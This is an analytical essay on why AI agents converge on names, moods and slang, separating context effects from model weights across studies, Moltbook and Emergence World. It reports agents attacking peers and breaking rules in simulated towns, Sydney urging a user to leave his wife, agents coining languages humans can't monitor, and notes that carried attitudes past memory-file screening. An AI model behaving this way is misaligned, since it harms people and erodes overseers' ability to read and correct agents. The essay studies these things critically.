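*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study ran 60-message conversations between copies of each of seven models, and four models settled into the bliss state: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for Sonnet 4.5 may differ because the bliss state was defined differently. Anthropic counted endings full of capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The study used a judge model to sort the conversations into six phases and counted the last two, one of which was any convergence on spiritual or meditative language. It also used a different opening prompt and only five conversations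 per model. In any case, the state occurs in some models from other companies, but not in every model.

They then tested whether these conversations, written by copies of the same models, changed the beliefs a model stated afterwards. They put a finished conversation into the context windows of six of the models and gave them a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Scores on all four scales were higher than when the models started without a conversation. On a second, broader questionnaire, the conversation changed more answers than its opening prompt alone did.

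Models also settle into habits when the conversation has a set topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate controversial questions for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Each model's debates ended in a separate cluster, even when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. When two different models debated, they moved towards each other, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners. If agents running on different models start to sound alike, they may mainly be adopting the habits of one model.

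### Notes, summaries and shared boards

These effects can outlast a conversation because many agents keep a memory file of notes, which a program later pastes into the context window of a new instance. If an agent writes "we're the Lanterns, sign posts that way", tomorrow's instance will probably sign that way too, though it had no part in choosing the name. A shared board also carries text into the context windows of other agents, including ones that run on different models.

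An agent's notes can remain in use after its weights are replaced. Anthropic runs a Claude bot in its staff chat, and when the company moved the bot to a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, the bot wrote that it had "read the continuity notes" and so knew about an old joke involving a lawyer. In a comment that Anthropic published, the bot said this was "a bit like waking up with someone else's diary". Anyone who followed the chat would have seen one character with a continuous history, although both the instance and the weights were new.

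When an agent on a long job has nearly filled its context window, a program replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction could in principle erase a change of character along with the details, but Ding and colleagues found that it didn't do so reliably. In one session of 1,242 turns, the gap between real text and filler survived five compactions. They restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected style of answer. Control exchanges suggested that much of this effect came from the interruption rather than the reminder's content.

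Imas, Hall and Nguyen tested whether notes can carry an attitude from one instance to the next. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Free Systems, 2026) reports their experiment, which covered 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback, while for the other half, the manager rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also tested every combination of pay, the manager's tone and whether weak performers risked being shut down. Afterwards each agent rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

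Agents that had experienced the repeated rejections were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. Their ratings changed most for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". Pay and the manager's manner made little difference. The shifts were about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most 0.3 points. In Sonnet 4.5, the largest shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium to large effect. A shift can be small on the scale but large in standard deviations when a model gives nearly the same rating every time, because its standard deviation is then small.

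In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future instance that would work in a different setting. New instances read the notes and then did the easy version of the job. They still gave more radical answers if their notes came from agents whose work the manager had kept rejecting than if the notes came from agents in the easy condition. The notes mostly described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a company that searched its memory files for political opinions would have found little to delete.

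Since the same models worked under both conditions, the difference in attitudes must come from the text. It's less clear which part of the text was responsible, because the rejected agents got more rounds of work, more criticism and less explanation. A third group with six rounds of friendly, specific feedback would help to separate these factors. The ratings also measure only stated attitudes. Nobody measured whether the agents worked less carefully, and some of their writing showed that they had recognised the situation as a test. Free Systems accepts that the agents were role-playing in a sense. An agent that reads six unexplained rejections may simply continue in the voice of a fed-up employee, which is common in its training text.

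### Agreement without communication

Shared text is an obvious explanation when several agents use the same name, but copies of one model can agree without any contact. Suppose the company's instructions mention a night shift, and that a single copy, asked to name its team, says "the Lanterns" with probability 0.8. The company asks ten copies separately. The probability that at least eight choose the name is

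45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

The first term covers exactly eight copies choosing the name (there are 45 ways to pick the two that differ), the second covers nine, and the third covers all ten. So eight or more copies agree on the name about two times in three, even without a message board. If each copy had only a 10% chance of choosing the name, this would happen less than once in two million tries, and the company would have good reason to look for a shared file or a leak. How surprising the agreement is depends almost entirely on how often one copy chooses the name on its own, which reports about agents seldom mention.

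Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, which brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several separate, unrelated conversations about philosophy. If ten agents running on that model all praised Fisher on a shared board, it might look as though one had converted the others.

Agreement among ten copies of a model therefore doesn't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. If they all write that the engineer treats agents unfairly, they have read the same board with the same weights, so any mistake in how the model reads it will appear in all ten answers. The answers do show how consistently the model gives that answer. Using different models helps, but their answers may not be fully independent either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues declined to treat their eight models, from six companies, as independent because the models share training data and methods.

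### Tests that separate context from weights

Four tests show what the text contributes, and each rules something out whichever way it goes.

| Test | If the behaviour stops | If the behaviour continues |
|---|---|---|
| Blank restart: same model and instructions, empty board, no saved files | Text from the earlier run was sustaining it | The instructions, the tools or the weights are enough to produce it |
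| Remove only the memory file | The file was carrying it to new instances | The cause lies in the board, the instructions or the weights |
| Give the same transcript to a different model | The first model's weights mattered | The transcript is enough to produce it in both models |
| Neutral wording of instructions and questions | The original wording was prompting it | That wording wasn't necessary |

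Each test needs to be run several times. If fresh Lanterns choose a group name 30% of the time, a single blank restart won't show the habit 70% of the time. The chance that none of ten restarts would show it is only about 3%.

Researchers also have to keep their questions out of the text the agents read. If an engineer asks on the board whether the agents enjoy being Lanterns, the post repeats the name and introduces the idea that they might enjoy it. Ding and colleagues avoided this by questioning disposable copies of the agents, and Seckin and colleagues kept their questionnaires out of the conversation history.

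The transcript test is easy to over-interpret. If a second model reads forty posts signed "the Lanterns" and signs the forty-first the same way, the text was enough to produce the signature. The first model could still have a trained habit of inventing names, since something had to produce the name before it appeared in the text. The test is most informative when run on many models, as Ding and colleagues did. Most of their 23 models changed after reading the same session, so the text had an effect, but the amount of change varied widely, which shows that the effect also depends on the weights.

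A behaviour that survives a blank restart could still come from the instructions or tools, which the restart leaves in place. The company should therefore vary the tasks, wording and tools too. If the behaviour keeps coming back, the weights are the likely source, because they are the main thing the runs have in common. The bliss state comes close to passing this test. Anthropic's opening prompts varied, though nearly all of them invited two copies to do as they pleased. But Opus 4 also reached the state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

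The same method can give different results for different parts of one story. Suppose the company runs a hundred varied blank starts. The name "Lanterns" appears in two runs, some group name appears in sixty, and agents say they prefer each other to people only when the engineer's question suggests the comparison. "Lanterns" would then be an accident of the first board, and the preference would be largely a product of the question. Only the habit of naming the group would be worth looking for in the weights.

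## Anecdotes, screenshots and the Moltbook network

Someone who sees the engineer's screenshot of the Lanterns online can't run a blank restart, because it shows a few posts but not the company's instructions, the earlier posts on the board or the name of the model. It also doesn't show who typed the words or how many attempts came before. If a chatbot gives a startling answer 2% of the time, someone who regenerates the reply 35 times has about an even chance of getting one, and will probably post only that one.

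### The arithmetic of striking cases

The same selection happens across millions of users. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a line startling enough to share. Ten million conversations would then produce about 100 such lines, and hardly anyone would share the other conversations.

The probability of at least one startling line in n conversations, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

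With the figures above, the probability of at least one startling line is practically 1. If such lines were ten times rarer, there would still be about ten, and the probability would still be above 99.99%. A viral screenshot is therefore almost equally likely at either rate, so it can't help anyone decide between them.

A busy platform can quickly produce many startling items even if they are rare. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026 and by 29 March reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). If one in 100,000 of these were startling, there would be about 170 startling items in two months.

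A striking behaviour is not necessarily rare. A single transcript of two Claude models trading spiral emoji would have looked like a fluke, yet Anthropic found that most such conversations went that way. Establishing how common a behaviour is requires also counting the conversations in which it doesn't appear.

### Three earlier episodes

In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to haggle over books, hats and balls. The bots produced garbled English, such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", because the training rewarded good deals but not readable sentences. News stories called this a secret language and claimed that alarmed engineers had shut the bots down. In fact, the researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let one bot learn while keeping the other fixed, which held the language closer to English.

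In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He released a transcript that read like one long interview but was assembled from several sessions, with his questions edited. In one question, he said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. When a Washington Post reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine replied that LaMDA was telling her what she wanted to hear, but that would explain its answers in his transcript equally well.

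In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times published the full transcript of a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Readers could see from the transcript that Roose had brought up Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self" and invited the chatbot to describe its own. Sydney was Microsoft's internal codename for the chatbot and appeared in its hidden instructions. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five turns.

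Such stories can also influence later ones. In Fortune (2026), Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the Facebook bots, described the Moltbook agents' discussions of private languages as "an echo of an echo of an echo", since the agents had no doubt absorbed coverage of his experiment in training.

### What people reported from Moltbook

Moltbook works like Reddit, with accounts that post, comment and vote in topical communities. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, invited humans only to observe. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* describes calls for "bot rights", an agent that complained about people taking screenshots of bots, and another that claimed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Other accounts declared humanity obsolete or proposed a secret language. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes an early post that called the site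 "a space FOR agents", as opposed to "agents performing for humans".

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found on 2 February that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered Moltbook agents (1.3%) had ever posted. The platform's own figures, which showed more than 1.7 million accounts within days, had made the activity look like a mass movement.

### How owners set up and steered their agents

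To join Moltbook, an owner runs an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to everyday software. The owner also claims the agent with a public post on Twitter/X. A timer called the "heartbeat" then wakes the agent every few hours to read the feed and decide whether to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the text files that specify the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

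The most important of these files is SOUL.md, which OpenClaw puts into the agent's instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the default version, which begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It instructs the agent to have opinions and allows it to "prefer things". So even an agent whose owner never edited the file has an instruction to show preferences. Moltbook supplied a second file, SKILL.md, which suggested topics for posts, including "AI/agent life". Outsiders who read a post about what it means to be an agent could not see either file in the agent's context window.

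Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners and found that 50 had changed their agent's set-up. In separate interviews, one owner described widening his agent's subject from food prices to finance because its replies had become repetitive. Another had started his agent from his own artistic experiment. The survey covered only agents whose posts stood out from other agents', and fewer than one in five invited owners gave a usable answer, so owners in general may be less involved.

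Luo and colleagues looked for owners' influence by comparing the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features, including topics, moral vocabulary, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agent had no public biography. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits from everyday use, such as chats and files. That may be right, but an agent with no public biography may still have a filled-in SOUL.md, which the public can't see. Owners who secretly wrote their agents' posts by hand would also produce this resemblance.

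### Who wrote the posts

According to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz explained that anyone with an API key, the password a program uses to connect to Moltbook, could post their own text as an agent's. Wiz researchers also found the site's database open to anyone, and Roytburg (2026) reported their estimate that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

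Three of the most viral screenshots showed agents discussing private communication. Fortune reported that a researcher had traced two of them to people marketing AI messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that didn't exist. The Daily Dot described an X user who posted screenshots of himself directing a bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". His screenshots are also anecdotes and need the same checking as the ones he was debunking.

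These cases establish that people faked or ordered some posts, but not how many. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate the share from timing. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

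Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Three posts in quick succession and then a 15-hour silence would give a CoV well over 1. Li called accounts with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1 human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% human-influenced and the rest in between. The other 82% of the 55,932 accounts had posted too little to classify.

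Li then looked up the first account to post on each of six themes that had made headlines and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown that followed the Wiz discovery.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of content after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
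| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold |
| Secret language | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold |

Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven and stressed that none began with a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so the chance that four picked at random would include none is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The declines after the shutdown are also weak evidence for that conclusion. The phrase "my human" declined more than consciousness or Crustafarianism did, although Li traces it to the suggestions in SKILL.md and not to individual owners. A fad that was wearing off would also have declined.

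Irregular gaps between posts don't necessarily mean that a person intervened. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time has a CoV of √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. One long break, such as when a laptop is switched off, can raise the CoV further. An agent that makes 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one break of 44 hours, has a CoV of about 1.5, which puts it among the human-influenced accounts. Regular gaps don't prove independence either, since an owner can write a manifesto into SOUL.md and have the agent publish it at its scheduled heartbeat.

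Li had no posts of known authorship to test the method on and relied mainly on the shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li gives two incompatible accounts of what followed. One is that human-influenced accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and the other is that agents on a heartbeat resumed before their owners re-engaged. Li also puts the shutdown at 44 hours, but its stated start and end, 31 January and 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. A separate dataset shows 19,753 accounts interacting on 2 February, which suggests that the site was back by then. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the 54.8% is best read as the share of classified accounts that posted irregularly.

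Li's evidence on comments is stronger. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Someone was almost certainly running the accounts from a script, so a reader who took the comments as a sign that many agents were interested would have been misled.

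### Who speaks as "we agents"

A few accounts can also make a shared identity look widespread. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied Moltbook over 15 days in April and May. They counted a post as a strong identity claim if it spoke for AI agents as a group and did at least two of three other things: described a situation agents share, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or asserted what agents are owed or what threatens them.

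Of the 1,362 posts in the main analysis, 78 met the definition. They came from 26 of 227 authors, and two authors wrote 44% of them. The analysis did not establish that news about law and regulation prompts agents to speak as a group. Posts about such news contained strong claims about four times as often as posts unrelated to news, but one author wrote 46% of the claims in that category, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between authors.

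A language model classified the posts, and a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 that the first had counted as strong claims, so the true number of strong claims may be lower. Cha and Kim couldn't verify that every account was an AI, and they note that a few busy accounts with prompts that focus on identity would produce the same pattern. A headline saying that Moltbook's agents see themselves as a people would be based on posts from about two dozen accounts.

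### Whether the agents influenced one another

If a religion had spread from agent to agent, contact should have changed what agents wrote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this on 290,251 posts from the site's first 12 days. They compared the meaning of posts numerically, as Ko and Geiping did with debates, and ran three tests:

- **Votes.** They took an agent's posts in batches of, for example, ten, and checked whether the next batch moved towards the posts that had scored best and away from those that had scored worst. It did so no more than when they shuffled the scores at random.
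- **Comments.** They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another post. Its writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.
- **Shared reference points.** They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen got any comments, and only one got recommendations that pointed to something real.

A plausible reason is that a post can't affect what an agent writes after a later heartbeat unless the agent saved something about the post to a file or kept the session open.

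The tests could still have missed some kinds of influence. An agent that began signing its posts as a Crustafarian but kept writing about software as before would barely change its score on a measure of average meaning. The comment test used windows of around 20 posts on each side, but the average account had written only about seven in total, so the result describes the heaviest posters. Li and colleagues also treated every account as an agent, so any scripts that ignore votes would push the results towards no influence, regardless of how real agents behave.

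Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a month of data on 148,000 agents and reached a different conclusion. They report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. They measured the share of each agent's posts that came after that post. If early posts drew more upvotes, as could easily happen on a site that was briefly famous, this share would exceed one half even without any response to votes.

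Feng and colleagues have better evidence of a common reaction. When automated posts for minting a crypto token flooded the site, they found 886 posts about the flood in communities unrelated to crypto, of which 305 were complaints. Agents complained even in communities the flood hadn't reached. This looks like agents defending a norm, but a model trained on human forums would probably complain about spam without learning to from other agents.

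Over a longer period, agents' posts did grow slightly more alike. Lai and colleagues followed posts up to mid-June and measured how far each agent's posts were from the most similar posts by others. The average distance was 0.32, and it shrank by 0.0024 a week over an agent's first four weeks. When they compared older and newer agents in the same week, the difference was smaller and could have been zero. Even real convergence wouldn't show that agents influenced each other, since their posts can grow more alike without the agents reading each other.

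### What an anecdote is good for

A single genuine case shows that a model can produce a given output. It can also give researchers something to investigate. Roose's transcript drew attention to long conversations, and later measurements found that models drift in them. The garbled haggling was a real effect of training two bots against each other, although the story about a secret language was wrong.

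Researchers could also test whether agents tend to form religions like Crustafarianism without human direction. They could put several hundred agents with the default SOUL.md on a private copy of Moltbook, with no owners, and count how often a religion appears. They could then delete "You're becoming someone" and the suggested topics, and count again. If religions kept appearing, the public story would have reflected a real tendency among the agents, regardless of who wrote the founding post.

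For anyone else to check an anecdote, its author would have to publish at least:

1. the exact model and version, with its settings;
2. everything in the context window, including instructions, persona and memory files, and the whole preceding conversation;
3. the unedited output, with a log from the company running the model to show that the model produced it;
4. every point at which a person typed, edited, approved or scheduled something;
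5. the number of attempts or conversations from which the author picked this one, and how;
6. the results of several reruns from the same starting point.

The founding post of Crustafarianism meets almost none of these conditions. The public can see its text ("The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain"), the account that posted it and the time, 20:40 UTC on 29 January. Moltbook's records might show which key submitted the post, but not whether a model or a person chose the words. The owner would hold the SOUL.md file and any chat in which they proposed a lobster church, so the platform couldn't complete the record without the owner's help.

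## Shared words and group names in simulated societies

On Moltbook, outsiders can't tell whether the lobster religion spread among agents or among their owners. Researchers who build a simulated society avoid that problem because they choose the models, write the instructions and keep every message. In the simplest simulated societies, the agents have only one thing to agree on.

### The naming game

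Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents, all copies of one language model, play a naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Before choosing, each agent saw a record of its last five meetings, with its own choices, its partners' choices and the points. The program shuffled the list every time so that no letter benefited from its position.

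The agents are never told that they belong to a group. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the model has to pick for Player 1. The partner actually keeps changing, but an agent's context window doesn't include this information.

A smaller version with two letters, Q and M, shows how agreement spreads. Ashery and colleagues measured how the model Llama 3.1 70B chooses after each possible history. With no history, it picks M 51% of the time. After a match it repeats its letter about 99% of the time, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to the letter its partner used. With those habits, the first five meetings among four agents might go like this:

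| Meeting | What happens | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agent 1 picks Q and agent 2 picks M, both at random | Agent 1: −50, agent 2: −50 |
| 1 and 3 | Agent 1 switches to M, and agent 3 happens to pick M | Agent 1: 50, agent 3: 100 |
| 2 and 3 | Agent 2 has switched to Q, while agent 3 stays with M | Agent 2: −100, agent 3: 50 |
| 1 and 4 | Agent 1 stays with M, and agent 4 happens to pick M | Agent 1: 150, agent 4: 100 |
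| 2 and 4 | Agent 2 goes back to M, and agent 4 stays with M | Agent 2: 0, agent 4: 200 |

Agent 3 has just failed with M, so it would probably try Q next. But the other three have just succeeded with M, so agent 3 would probably fail again and have a reason to return to M.

In the full game, groups running on each of four models reached the point where every agent gave the same letter. Groups running on three of the models agreed by about the fifteenth round of play across the population, and those running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 copies of Llama 3 also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

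### What the reward explains

The researchers largely built the agreement into the game, since an agent that gains points for matching will try to match. The game comes from a mathematical model with no language model in it, where each agent is just a list of words. One agent sends the other a word from its list. If the other agent already has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the other agent adds it. Groups of these agents also end up sharing a single word, and their success rate rises along much the same curve as that of the language models, so the agreement can be explained without friendship.

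The researchers did not reward group-wide agreement. An agent earns points for matching its current partner, so the common letter is a by-product of many separate meetings. It is interesting that groups can reach agreement this way, but this was known before anyone tried it with language models.

A match on Q earns the same reward as a match on M, so the reward can't explain which letter wins. Ashery and colleagues ran the two-letter game 40 times with each model. To test how firmly the groups held to a letter, they filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, added agents that always played the other, and counted how many it took to convert the group.

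| Model | First choices that were M | Runs ending on M, out of 40 | Stubborn agents needed to overturn M | Stubborn agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

A single copy of Llama 3.1 has practically no preference between the letters, yet its groups always chose M. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. If chance alone picked the winner, all 40 runs would end on the same letter about once in 550 billion tries. The evidence for collective bias in Claude is weaker, at least for this pair, since a fair coin gives a split as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the letters. With F and J, Llama 3 ended on F in only 24 of 40 runs.

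The bias comes from how the model responds to its own history. If an agent running on Llama 3.1 tries M, then Q, and fails both times, it goes back to M with a probability of 85%. If it tries Q first, then M, and fails both times, it goes back to Q with a probability of only 45%. These figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Across the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M averages 56% by the third meeting, and each additional choice of M makes M more likely to succeed in the next meeting.

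Ashery and colleagues also found a bias in a base model, Llama 3.1 without post-training, so post-training can't be the only source of such biases. At first, the model chose each of two random strings about equally often, but by the second meeting it was choosing one of them 63% of the time.

If copies have no contact, a company can predict well how much they will agree from how often a single copy picks "the Lanterns". Once copies can react to each other, that rate may be of little use. The company could test a single copy, find no preference for the name, and still see every group adopt it.

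In the most extreme case, one stubborn agent in 48 was enough to switch a whole group of Llama 3 copies from Q to M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any stubborn agents, while Llama 2 groups kept M until two thirds of the agents were pushing Q. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was around 25%. So when every agent on a board uses the same name, it may be because one participant kept repeating it, and on an open platform that participant could be a script or a person.

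### Agreement without points

Ashery and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which language models reached consensus without any incentive, although only in groups up to a certain size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) attributes this limit to the "majority force", which is how strongly an agent tends to adopt the choice of the majority. The force weakens as the group grows, and beyond a critical size agreement becomes practically unattainable.

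A formula that physicists use for magnets shows why there should be a sharp threshold. Let m be the lead of the more popular option, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and let β be the strength of the majority force. Each agent then picks the popular option with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

A lead grows when β is above 1 and shrinks when β is below 1. With β at 1.5, a lead of 20 percentage points rises to about 29 when everyone chooses again, and it keeps growing until most agents agree. With β at 0.5, the same lead falls to about 10 points and soon disappears.

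The critical size grew exponentially with a model's language ability. For the most advanced models in the study, it exceeded the size of informal human groups, which the study puts at 150 to 300 people. Öz's account of 1,000 agents that agreed on meaningless options without a reward fits that pattern. Newer models may therefore adopt a common word in larger groups than older ones could, which makes it less impressive when they do.

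Conformity of this kind is also weak evidence of attachment to a group, because an agent that copies whatever most others choose would copy a majority of strangers just as readily.

Agents may develop a whole language if a task rewards brevity. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which each one knew different things and a budget limited their communication. Sufficiently able models developed new languages when they also had a postmortem stage, where they could review what had happened together. The languages had rules for building new expressions, and newly added agents could learn them. Some models too weak to create such a language could still learn one. The researchers reasonably worry that people can't monitor what they can't read. But a tight budget is enough reason for agents to abbreviate, whatever their relations with each other.

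### Emergence World

The best-known simulated societies in the headlines are a set of towns built by Emergence AI, a New York company. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, a 15-day study that the company published in May. The study had five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four.

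Each town had more than 40 places, including a library and a police station, and its agents had over 120 tools for moving, talking, trading and voting. Agents that ran out of energy died. Agents could pass laws or remove one another with 70% of the vote. Their currency was computing credits, which they could also give away.

All ten Claude agents survived, and the platform recorded no crimes by them. They cast 98% of their votes on 58 proposals in favour. The Grok agents attacked each other, burned buildings and were all dead within four days. All the Gemini agents survived, though crimes continued until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents died without casting a vote. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

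Agents in *Emergence World* start with names and jobs that the company assigned, along with profiles containing personality traits, goals and backstories, according to the project page. Lovely, for example, is the "Community Anchor", who "builds social fabric, preserves shared history and culture". In the mixed town, Lovely ran on Claude and used 47 bricks to build a monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues present the monument as an example of constructive behaviour that short tests would miss. It may well be one, but a reader would expect Lovely in particular to build a memorial, because its assigned job includes preserving shared history.

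The platform also supplied the vocabulary for relationships. Each agent had a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, in which it could assign any of 20 labels, including "collaborator", "rival", "best friend" and "romantic partner". Shaastra (2026), a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reported that two agents fell in love, which is less surprising given that "romantic partner" was one of the labels. The Gemini agents declared relationships for 43 of the 90 possible pairings (counting each direction separately), while the Claude agents used only five of the 20 labels. These labels record stated attitudes, and an agent gives up nothing by choosing one.

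Roles can't explain the differences between the study's five towns, because all five had the same ones. Kade, the risk researcher, broke explicit rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents. The rate differed about fiftyfold with the same role, though the agents around Kade also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Identical roles could account for things the towns had in common, such as agents forming relationships or preserving a shared past. Testing that would require running a town without profiles.

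### "Cold hands" and "the ledger remembers"

The second version, Emergence World 2, came out in September 2026 and prompted the stories about agents inventing a language. Seven of its worlds each used models from a single developer, and an eighth mixed them. This is consistent with the different counts in news reports. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counted seven worlds, each run by different bots. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, based on a reading of the company's full report, counted eight. Most worlds ran for 16 days and again started with ten agents.

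La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* names the seven models. Four are American (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), two are Chinese (DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max) and one, Mistral Medium 3.5, is French. The Grok world again died out on the fourth day. La Nación also gives counts for some of the expressions that caught on:

| Expression | World | Meaning | Uses |
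|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | What an agent does stays on record and affects how others judge it | Almost 5,000 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, used as evidence | 863 |

Claude agents also spoke of "cold hands". One said that a paper had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time, which presumably meant that three independent reviewers had improved it. In the DeepSeek world, a "forge-smith" was a program that made tools for the others.

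The phrase's almost 5,000 uses average only about 31 per agent per day, if all ten agents lasted the full 16 days. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) aptly compares the phrase to a stamp. Agents that reread their own and others' messages will tend to repeat a phrase once it appears in them, as the Lanterns did with their name.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. He helped develop the naming game and sees the same process here, in which one agent introduces a term, others adopt it, and soon they use it without explanation. These expressions are stronger evidence of spontaneity than the naming game can offer, because the agents didn't choose them from a list. He notes that OpenAI's agents also developed shorthand on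 a message board.

The agents' surroundings still gave them material for these terms. A town with a currency and stored records makes "ledger" an obvious metaphor. "Cold read" is ordinary English for reading something without preparation, and statisticians use "null" for a result that shows nothing. Agents in the Claude world and the mixed world both used "cold" to mean independent, which is more likely to reflect the models' shared English vocabulary, or the presence of Claude agents in both worlds, than coincidence. According to Barkley, the company also subjected the agents to phishing attacks and false information, so a short term for "somebody independent has checked this" would be useful.

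These expressions are about checking work, taking responsibility and keeping records, and none of them names a group. A team of auditors might come up with similar ones.

### How many messages were unintelligible

The most widely repeated figure was the share of messages that people supposedly couldn't understand. La Nación wrote that this share rose sharply in the first days, reaching nearly 55% for Gemini, 50% for GPT and over 40% for Claude. The Insider gave 40%, 35% and 30%, respectively. La Nación may be describing peaks and The Insider totals for the whole run, but neither account confirms this.

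More importantly, La Nación reported that the researchers had difficulty understanding the messages, while The Insider reported that other language models rated them. Those models were instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. The 40% is therefore the share of messages that a model thought such an observer would fail to understand, not the share that an actual reader failed to understand.

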